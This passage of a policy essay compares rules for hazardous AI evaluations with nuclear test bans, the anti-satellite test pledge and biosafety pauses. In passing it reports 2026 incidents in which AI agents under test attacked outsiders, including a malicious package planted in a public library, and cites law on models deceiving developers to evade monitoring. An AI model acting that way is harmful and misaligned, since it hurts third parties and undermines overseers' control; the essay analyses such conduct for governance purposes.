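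The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. Companies that follow it are also expected to test thoroughly enough not to underestimate a model's abilities.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers more of what developers do internally. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer is therefore legally required to contain dangerous tests if its framework says it will, but developers decide which commitments to include.

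SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most kinds involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, but one requires only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to draw out such deception. ExploitGym tested hacking, so the exclusion might not apply to the Hugging Face attack, but California would still have to show the greater catastrophic risk. The two claims in California's November suit rest on older and broader laws.

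New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a system in which developers can submit a model for federal review before release and the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks. The review window lasts 30 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement. A company that never planned to release a model would have no reason to submit it.

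### When measuring a danger creates one

European rules require a developer to find out how dangerous its model is, which may mean testing without safeguards. But if the model then attacks a third party, a plaintiff can cite the missing safeguards as evidence of recklessness. The American executive order likewise encourages tests of dangerous abilities while calling for more prosecutions of AI-enabled hacking.

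A developer can usually meet both duties by removing the model's safeguards and testing it in a sealed range, because none of these rules requires a tester to connect a model to the open internet. The duties conflict more seriously in the few tests that need live access, and no statute described here specifies when the information gained would justify the risk. A court could address this through California's nuisance claim, but only for one company and after the harm has occurred.

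Liability can also discourage companies from searching for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident because it kept searching its records, and every incident it disclosed could become evidence against it. A company that avoided searching would have less to disclose and might look safer. California's suit partly counters this incentive by treating OpenAI's incomplete disclosure as part of the wrongdoing. A clear duty to search for and report incidents, including minor ones and those involving internal models, would counter it more directly.

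### Bills since July 2026

Mills reports that senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA, the hacking law, to "AI agent operators". Its effect would depend largely on who counts as an operator. In a test like Irregular's, that could be the company that built the environment, the developer that supplied the model, or both. Bailey doubts that such a change would help, partly because hacking laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used. Legislators would also need to decide whether to exempt careful evaluators, since the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research does not have the force of law.

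Another proposal would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. This would help if a company had no quick way to stop a model, but in OpenAI's September breach, staff could have ended the run sooner and were unsure whether they should. A shutdown law would therefore do more if it also specified when developers must shut a system down.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. The Next Web reports this as a demand, not a bill. Neither the Hawley–Murphy bill nor the shutdown requirement appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Any bill Congress has not passed when its current session ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

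## What do the nuclear test bans teach?

No law yet sets specific limits on hazardous AI tests, but governments have been negotiating limits on nuclear test explosions since the 1950s. Each agreement they reached left the states involved with some way to keep developing or maintaining their weapons.

| Bargain | What states gave up | What they could still do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
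| Moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests | Resume whenever they chose | No agreed system |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in outer space and under water | Test underground | From a distance, with their own instruments |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Test below that limit | From a distance, and from 1990 also at the test site |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 (not in force) | All nuclear explosions | Run simulations and experiments without a chain reaction | A global monitoring network, with inspections only once the treaty is in force |

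A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.

### A halt that lasted three years

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, which put the United States under pressure to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain also halted theirs. As Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), all three countries held last-minute tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

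The three governments never agreed how to verify the halt, and military leaders in Washington and Moscow wanted to end it. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After that, the United States rejected any halt to underground tests without a formal agreement, according to the arms-control agency's own official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968).

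The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic declared in 2026 were similarly easy to end. An AI moratorium could also set off a much larger rush of last-minute tests, because a laboratory can run thousands in a few days.

A testing moratorium can last for decades. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and by the mid-1990s it had another way to check that its weapons worked. A halt to live AI tests is also more likely to last if contained tests can provide most of the same information.

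### Why tests in the air, in space and under water came first

Fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion scatters, harmed people far from the test sites. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing damaged health, although its own studies cast doubt on this. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Protests against testing spread around the world.

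States could also detect these explosions without entering each other's territory. ACDA later described the 1963 treaty as banning all tests the United States could detect on its own.

Finally, the military could keep testing underground, although this cost more. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, and negotiators agreed after only 12 days of talks, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, accepted it on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring.

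The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did much more for public health than for arms control. It ended atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but underground tests became routine and the arms race continued. France and China did not join and later tested in the atmosphere.

A ban on live AI tests that can reach outsiders would be a similar bargain, allowing testing to continue in sealed ranges as nuclear testing continued underground. Public pressure for it may be weaker, because fallout threatened almost everyone, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 affected a limited number of organisations and caused no reported deaths.

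A more serious difference is how easily violations can be detected. Larger explosions in the atmosphere spread more fallout and were easier to detect, so the worst violations were the hardest to hide. An AI agent can do serious damage without producing a signal another government could detect, and in Anthropic's incidents even some of the victims had noticed nothing.

The 1963 treaty also has a useful rule about leaks. It bans any underground explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible, with no exception for accidents (official text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1964). An AI rule could likewise forbid any test that affects outsiders, even if the tester believed the environment was sealed.

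Enforcing the leak rule was harder. National Security Archive (2013) published documents showing that both superpowers' underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. Neither side publicly criticised the other over these possible breaches. AI developers and governments might also keep quiet about each other's leaks, because several of them have had their own. A rule that relies on rivals to complain could therefore fail when all of them have had leaks, which would make a duty to report leaks to the people affected more important.

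### Three inspections or seven?

Instruments in the early 1960s could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious events each year.

The United States demanded fewer inspections as the talks went on. A common early figure was 20 a year. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

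A simple calculation shows what the numbers meant. Burr and Montford explain that the figure of 20 came from the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 events a year. Suppose that *m* of *N* events are secret tests and that inspectors choose *k* events at random. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the chance of inspecting at least one secret test is:

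1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting a single secret test | Chance of inspecting at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

These figures are illustrative. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, though an inspection would not always have found proof. But the table shows why neither side could settle the matter scientifically. Seven inspections would have been much better than three at catching a series of tests, yet a state could probably have got away with a single test under either number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI policy, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

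Better instruments soon closed the technical gap. By July 1965, ACDA estimated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. When seismologists can identify more earthquakes, inspectors have fewer unidentified events to choose from. But the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of two or three inspections after signing the 1963 treaty.

The two sides failed to agree on how inspections would work, as well as on how many there would be. Moscow suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and Khrushchev later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The suspicion was reasonable, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered to accept security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, but this did not resolve the dispute.

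An AI inspection would probably cause the same suspicion. A laboratory could fear that inspectors would learn how its best model works. One that had fallen behind could worry, as Khrushchev did, that inspectors would see how weak it was.

The inspection quota itself would be much harder to copy. Seismographs gave inspectors a list of suspicious events, but AI tests produce no such list because they look like other activity in a data centre. In 1965 the Joint Chiefs objected to a small number of nuclear inspections on related grounds, which apply even more strongly to AI. They argued that a secret test would be "undetected and unknown", so nobody would know to request an inspection.

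AI inspectors would have one advantage because tests usually leave detailed records, such as the transcripts in which Anthropic found its incidents. An inspector with complete records could check every run instead of a sample. It would be difficult to get a developer to hand over the records and to know whether they were complete.

### What a threshold requires

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban by 1974, but the United States resisted because it was concerned about verification and the reliability of its weapons. The two governments instead agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which left room for much weapons development.

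Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, as FAS's *TTBT* explains. The treaty then stalled in Washington over arguments about Soviet cheating. To check compliance from a distance, scientists had to estimate an explosion's energy from the size of its seismic signal. That estimate depends on the local rock, so the same signal could indicate a legal test at one site and a violation at another.

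In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments' success with leading to ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and the National Academies report that close cooperation under the treaty settled the long dispute over how seismic signals related to explosive yields. The two countries agreed on new rules for checking the treaty's yield limit in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after they had signed it.

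Two governments could do something similar with AI by running the same model on the same cyber range and comparing their results. They might learn whether their tests measure the same thing without revealing their best systems.

Choosing what to limit would be harder for AI tests than for nuclear tests. The energy of an explosion is a reasonable measure of its destructive power, but no single number measures how dangerous an AI test is to outsiders. Some proposals would cap the amount of computation used to train a model, but that amount is a poor guide to whether a test is connected to the internet. A modest model with an open connection can harm outsiders more easily than a much stronger one in a sealed test environment. A rule about hazardous tests would therefore work better if it set conditions for the test environment rather than a maximum model size.

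### A complete ban without full legal force

Negotiators in Geneva finished work on a complete ban in 1996 but could not adopt it because their conference required unanimity. Supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

A second obstacle remains, because the treaty enters into force only after 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999.

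The treaty still has some legal effect. By November 2026, 188 countries had signed it, and a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose even before it enters into force. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council said in 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat this treaty's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

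States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The treaty doesn't explain the whole decline, because the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had already stopped testing. But it probably helped make a new test politically damaging.

An AI agreement could also influence behaviour before it had full legal force. But it should avoid the entry-into-force rule of the 1996 test ban treaty, which gives each of 44 countries a veto. If the countries with the leading AI laboratories had the same power, one reluctant government could keep inspections from ever starting.

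### Building the monitoring network

The treaty's organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of its monitoring system. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that more than 90% of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. The network detects waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and tests the air for radioactive material.

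The network can detect a 500-ton explosion anywhere in the world, which beats the original goal of 1,000 tons. Russia withdrew its ratification but has kept its 32 stations running and still sends their data to Vienna, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive a political setback.

On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, but the organisation practises them. In November 2026 about 250 experts searched the Namibian desert for evidence of a simulated nuclear test. According to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), it was the third such exercise, after ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

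Scientists started designing the system long before governments agreed to the ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the treaty later adopted. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before a political agreement, but warns that AI governance cannot wait as long and would need short cycles of testing and revision.

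AI monitoring has a more basic problem than the shortage of time, because models change every few months and a monitor that works on one may miss what the next one does. Nuclear explosions shook the ground the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so the experts' early work remained useful.

### Zero yield, and how simulation replaced explosions

The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define the term. Its supporters interpret it as a "zero-yield" ban, which prohibits any experiment that starts a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, even if it releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. This standard allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium or uranium without starting such a reaction.

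Outsiders can hardly tell these experiments apart. Floyd acknowledges that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. A state can also hide a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The paper *Seismic verification of underground explosions* concluded that "a verifiable CTBT is a contradiction in terms" because no technology can rule out very small tests.

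That is a good argument against the ban only if very small tests matter a great deal. In 1965 ACDA had argued that undetected tests would normally be small and unlikely to change the strategic balance, and that a cheater would still risk getting caught. This reasoning is less reassuring for hazardous AI tests, because a small underground nuclear test may not harm outsiders, but an AI test can do all of its damage undetected.

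The ban became easier for nuclear states to accept because they found another way to maintain their weapons. Since 1994 the United States has relied on supercomputer simulations and other advanced tools, at a cost of billions of dollars. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy certify each year that the weapons still work, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Some experts think only explosive tests can give enough confidence in ageing warheads, but the annual certifications suggest the government can manage without such tests.

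Countries that ran more nuclear tests have more data for checking their simulations, so a test ban favours them. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' warnings that if the United States resumed explosive testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. AI companies with many old test results might similarly lose less from a ban on live tests than new competitors would. That could make the leading companies more willing to accept a ban and their competitors more suspicious of it.

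Cyber ranges are the closest AI equivalent to these nuclear simulations, but they are less reliable substitutes. Nuclear scientists mostly simulate weapons they already understand and can compare the results with past explosions, while evaluators have no such history for a new model.

A simulation of a bomb also cannot explode, so nuclear states could leave their simulations largely unregulated. An AI agent on a cyber range is the same system that could attack a real network, and a mistaken connection can turn the simulation into the hazardous test it was supposed to replace. An AI agreement would therefore need safety rules for simulations as well.

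### The American instruction to resume testing

In October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the instruction was confusing because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump wanted to resume explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests.

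Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators in March 2026 that the government had not decided what kind of testing to do. He did not rule out underground explosions and argued that secret Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny testing. Russia says it will test if the United States does, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

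The evidence against China is hard to judge. In February DiNanno had accused it of testing on 22 June 2020 and of using an underground cavity to muffle the explosion. The monitoring organisation said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about what had happened, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, citing a New York Times article. DiNanno put the yields of Chinese tests in the hundreds of tons. A muffled test of that size could be too small for the network to detect, so the lack of a signal does not clear China or support the accusation.

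The United States has since tried to improve its ability to detect such tests. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of muffled test that China allegedly carried out.

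Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of early December 2026, the last publicly known nuclear explosive test was North Korea's in 2017.

DiNanno also said that the administration had not discussed resuming atmospheric tests. The 1963 treaty therefore seems more secure than the 1996 one, probably because such tests are easy to detect and their harm to outsiders is obvious. Suspicions of underground testing arise more easily and are harder to disprove, so an accusation alone can give a government a reason to resume its own tests.

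A ban on hazardous AI tests would aim to protect outsiders, as the first treaty did, but violations would be hard to detect, as they are under the second. A government could accuse a rival's laboratories of secret live tests and then demand the right to do the same. The Nevada experiment suggests a partial answer, which is for governments to stage harmless AI tests that imitate violations and measure how many the monitors catch.

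### Private testers and cheap repetition

The nuclear treaties bind states, whereas private companies run most of the leading AI tests. The 1963 treaty could still be a model for AI, because it requires each party to "prohibit" and "prevent" explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, as well as not to carry them out itself. A similar AI treaty would make governments responsible for stopping hazardous tests by companies.

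That duty was easy to carry out in 1963, when only governments had nuclear weapons. For AI, a government would need laws and inspectors for every company that could run a dangerous test, including outside evaluators such as Irregular. It would also need to settle who is responsible when a company in one country tests another company's model on servers in a third country.

Countries have conducted just over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, while Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs at a single company. Counting tests or announcing each one in advance would also be impractical at that scale. A rule could instead require approval for a series of runs in one environment, and new approval whenever the model or its internet access changed.

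Cheating also takes less effort with AI tests. To hide a nuclear explosion, a state may have to dig a huge cavity and fill it with instruments, and many people will know about the work. To run a live AI test in secret, a laboratory may only have to leave an internet connection open. It could also do this by accident, so a treaty that treated every open connection as a deliberate violation would wrongly accuse careless laboratories of cheating.

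## What does the pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests teach?

The nuclear test bans took years to negotiate. In April 2022 the United States tried a quicker way to limit anti-satellite weapons tests. It promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and asked other countries to make the same promise.

### Debris that stays in orbit

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to destroy a satellite. Countries have tested these missiles on their own satellites, so the tests are not attacks, but the fragments can stay in orbit for years and hit any country's spacecraft at thousands of miles per hour. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms* (2022), Kamala Harris, then US vice president, warned that a fragment the size of a basketball would destroy a satellite and that one as small as a grain of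 sand could seriously damage it.

China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a January 2007 test. The test created more than 3,500 fragments large enough to track, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Focus Issue* by the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the safe use of space. Five months after the test, NASA had to move its Terra satellite to avoid some of the debris, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports. A piece of the debris reportedly hit a Russian satellite in 2013, according to Payload's *Industry Backs International ASAT Ban*.

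Russia carried out a similar test in November 2021. Trackers had identified more than 1,600 fragments by the following April, and the count later passed 1,800. The debris endangered the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian. Harris said one of the Americans, Mark Vande Hei, had to shelter in an escape capsule in case debris hit the station.

Only the United States, in 2008, and India, in 2019, have destroyed a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from all anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Comparing that number with the figure for China's 2007 test suggests that this one test produced around nine-tenths of the remaining test debris. China hit its satellite at a high altitude, where there is little air to slow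 the fragments and bring them down.

### From one country's promise to a UN vote

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) of 18 April committed the United States "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". It cited Russia's test five months earlier and said the United States wanted to establish a new international norm. Canada made the same commitment in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022).

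On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). It calls on all states to commit not to conduct such tests, as an "urgent, initial measure". It also encourages further steps, including more moratoriums, that could contribute to a binding agreement. The General Assembly's voting record shows 155 countries in favour, nine against, including China and Russia, and nine abstaining, including India.

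Far fewer countries have made the pledge itself. The European Union's *Conference on Disarmament* (2026), a statement from 20 August, puts the number at 38, including all EU members. The Secure World Foundation gave the same figure for November 2024, so the pledge seems to have stopped attracting new countries, although none appears to have withdrawn.

In *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) studied official statements and interviewed diplomats and experts to find out why so many countries supported the resolution without making the pledge. Voting for the resolution committed a country to nothing. A South African official explained that a pledge was a more serious decision, and that many developing countries lacked the technical and legal experts to assess it. The Philippines has no anti-satellite missiles, and its representative thought the countries that do should pledge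 first. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites, only the United States has made the pledge.

As of early December 2026, there had been no publicly known destructive direct-ascent test since Russia's. This is weak evidence that the pledge works, because such tests were already rare. Eleven years passed between the American test and the Indian one with no pledge in place.

### What the wording leaves out

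Each part of the American promise narrows it:

| Wording | What the promise covers | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| "destructive" | Tests that destroy a satellite | Near misses and tests against simulated targets |
| "direct-ascent … missile" | Missiles launched from the Earth | Weapons already in orbit, lasers, jamming and hacking |
| "anti-satellite" | Satellites as targets | Interceptors fired at ballistic missiles |
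| "testing" | Tests | Developing, building and owning the weapons, and using them in war |

Some of this was deliberate. An official from a country allied with the United States told Sooi that Washington wanted to keep "a certain flexibility to operate in space", and that the pledge was worded with this in mind. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States could still develop direct-ascent weapons by testing them against simulated targets.

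China has never made the pledge, but its test in late October 2026 would not have broken it, because the weapon was already in orbit and the target was a missile. The Hindustan Times' *China fired satellite weapon at Earth-launched missile in landmark space test* cites Reuters' sources, who said that a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile in flight. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* cites two sources who said the test created no dangerous debris field. China's embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test.

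The United States is also developing weapons that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September it acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, later said that America had held back on space weapons to discourage other countries from building them, but that at some point this restraint "just becomes irresponsible" (Mint's *China's new space weapon can intercept missiles*). The pledge may have helped prevent more debris, but it has not stopped competition in space weapons.

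The word "testing" also creates a possible loophole. The United States presented its 2008 shoot-down as a way to protect people on the ground, and a Chinese expert told Sooi that the United States could do something similar again under another name. Russia has complained that the pledge does not define an anti-satellite test. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggests that states promise not to carry out any activity that intentionally creates large amounts of debris. This promise would apply whatever weapon a state used and whatever it called the event. It would also rule out a shoot-down that really was for safety, so some governments might want an exception.

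### Why the rule was easy to write and check

Diplomats have discussed an arms race in space at the UN since the 1980s and have repeatedly failed to agree on what counts as a space weapon. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) points out that a satellite with a robotic arm for clearing debris could also damage another satellite with it. A ban on space weapons would therefore have to distinguish between identical satellites by their owners' intentions.

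The United States and its allies avoided this problem by discussing behaviour instead, a change that the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes. Governments can agree that nobody should destroy a satellite in a test without agreeing on what the satellite is for.

Violations would also be hard to hide. Destroying a satellite creates hundreds or thousands of objects that radar can follow, and several countries and companies track objects in orbit. The United States argued at the UN that others could easily verify a country's compliance. Iran objected that the resolution contained no system of verification, but existing tracking can largely verify this particular ban without inspectors. A ban on developing anti-satellite missiles would be much harder to check, because missile-defence interceptors can also destroy satellites, as the 2008 shoot-down demonstrated.

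The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It already knew that its interceptor could hit a satellite, and it relies on satellites more than any other country, so it had more to lose from debris. The Department of Defense was among the pledge's earliest supporters. Countries with small space programmes also had good reasons to support a ban. Brazil and the Philippines argued that debris was a greater danger to them because they were less able to track it or move their satellites. Sooi concludes that presenting the resolution as a measure against debris was key to winning developing countries' votes.

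### The objection that it favours countries that have already tested

In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022), Russia, China and five other governments called the pledge "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. Russia mainly complained that under the pledge "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword". Countries that had already tested could threaten satellites, while others could never prove that they were able to retaliate.

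This description fits Iran, which made the same complaint, better than it fits Russia or China, which have both destroyed satellites. The Chinese expert interviewed by Sooi gave a more convincing version of the complaint for countries that have already tested. They no longer need a test to show that the missile works, but they might want one to signal determination in a severe crisis, and the pledge would take away that option. The expert added that China's opposition did not mean it was planning another test.

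Missile defence also gives the objection some force. The United States still tests interceptors against ballistic missiles, which gives it practice with technology that can destroy satellites. A Russian expert told Sooi that anti-satellite weapons and missile defence were closely connected, and questioned whether anyone would be ready to draw a line between them. This concern has grown since 2025, when the United States began Golden Dome, a missile-defence programme that is supposed to include interceptors in orbit.

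Supporters reply that the pledge is "capability neutral", meaning that it restricts one use of the technology but leaves every country free to develop it. A country can still fire a missile close to a satellite without hitting it, or at an empty point in space. Russia fired at empty points several times before its 2021 test, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, and China has relied on non-destructive tests since 2007. Sooi thinks such tests could deter an enemy as well as destructive ones do, but calls this a matter of judgement. A near miss is less dramatic than an explosion, but a rival with good radar would probably understand what it demonstrated.

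Russia and China would prefer a broader treaty. Their draft, updated in 2014, would ban placing weapons in outer space and threatening or using force against objects there. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) still supports it. The United States objects that the draft does not adequately define a weapon in space and lacks a strong system for checking compliance. France has pointed out that it does not address threats from the ground, such as the missiles used in all the destructive tests since 2007. The treaty would therefore leave out the main source of test debris. Since the pledge does not cover weapons in orbit, countries could in principle adopt both.

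They have not done so, mainly because of politics. Several of the people Sooi interviewed thought that rivalry between the great powers mattered more than the details of the resolution. The Chinese expert said it was very hard for China to support an American initiative, or for the United States to support a Chinese one. China also objected to the term "responsible" behaviour, which it saw as moral criticism of legal acts. The White House had called the Chinese and Russian tests reckless, although the United States had destroyed satellites itself.

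### What would count as debris in an AI test?

An AI agent can leave behind things that harm strangers after a test ends, such as the malicious package that Mythos 5 put in a public software library. Stolen passwords also remain usable until somebody changes them.

Much of this is easier to clean up than the orbital debris from 2007, which nobody has removed. The library, for example, soon removed the package. Stolen private data is more like debris, because its owner cannot get it back once others have copied it. The closest equivalent would be an agent that copied itself between computers until its developer could no longer control it, which did not happen in any of the main incidents in 2026.

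The harm from AI tests is also less visible. Radar can find fragments of a destroyed satellite even if the country responsible admits nothing, and the missile launch usually reveals which country it was. The victims of an AI agent may notice nothing, so an AI pledge, unlike the space pledge, would have to include a promise to search for incidents and report them.

Intention is another important difference. Governments destroy satellites on purpose, so they can keep the pledge by deciding not to. None of the testers in the 2026 incidents meant to attack outsiders, so an AI pledge would need to cover precautions as well as deliberate acts. It also shouldn't be limited to what is called a "test", because OpenAI's September breach happened during training.

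Self-interest helped the space pledge, but it also gives AI developers less reason for restraint. Debris threatens the satellites of the country that creates it, whereas an agent that breaks into a stranger's website usually leaves its developer's systems unharmed. The developer may still face a lawsuit or lose customers, but only if someone discovers the incident.

### Could a few leading laboratories begin?

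The United States made its pledge without negotiations, and six other countries had joined within about six months. A few AI developers could similarly start by promising not to run live evaluations that might affect people who had not consented. Countries that join the pledge can still test a missile by firing it past a satellite. Developers could likewise keep their models and test them in sealed test environments or on organisations that had agreed to take part.

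Who joined an AI pledge would matter more than how many did. Dozens of countries have promised not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests, but most of them could not carry one out anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Irregular and AISI were involved in all the main AI incidents disclosed in 2026. If all six made a pledge, it would cover a larger share of the known testers than the space pledge does. But developers in China and elsewhere may have had incidents that they did not disclose, so the known testers may not be representative of all testers.

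In November 2023, 26 aerospace firms signed a statement supporting the space pledge, as Space.com reported in *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*. These firms could be harmed by debris and had no missiles to give up. In AI, companies such as GitHub and Hugging Face are in a similar position and could put pressure on the laboratories. A pledge by a laboratory would mean more because it would restrict the laboratory's own conduct.

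The laboratories could also avoid the accusation of hypocrisy that the United States faced. Each of the four has had at least one incident, so they could present the pledge as a response to their own mistakes. Rivals would find that harder to dismiss than a pledge that began by calling other people's tests reckless. Chinese developers might still not join if their government saw the pledge as an American project.

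## What does the oversight of dangerous biological experiments teach?

Governments can keep the anti-satellite pledge by giving up one kind of test. Biologists have a harder problem because a dangerous experiment may also be useful, so since the 1970s scientists and governments have tried to judge biological experiments individually. AI evaluators are in a similar position because any workable rule must allow most tests.

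### Pauses by scientists and governments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a modified bacterium could escape and spread disease. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

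The pause was short and covered a few clearly described experiments, and the scientists who asked for it also worked out how to end it. But it was voluntary, and Soviet scientists carried on with recombinant DNA experiments.

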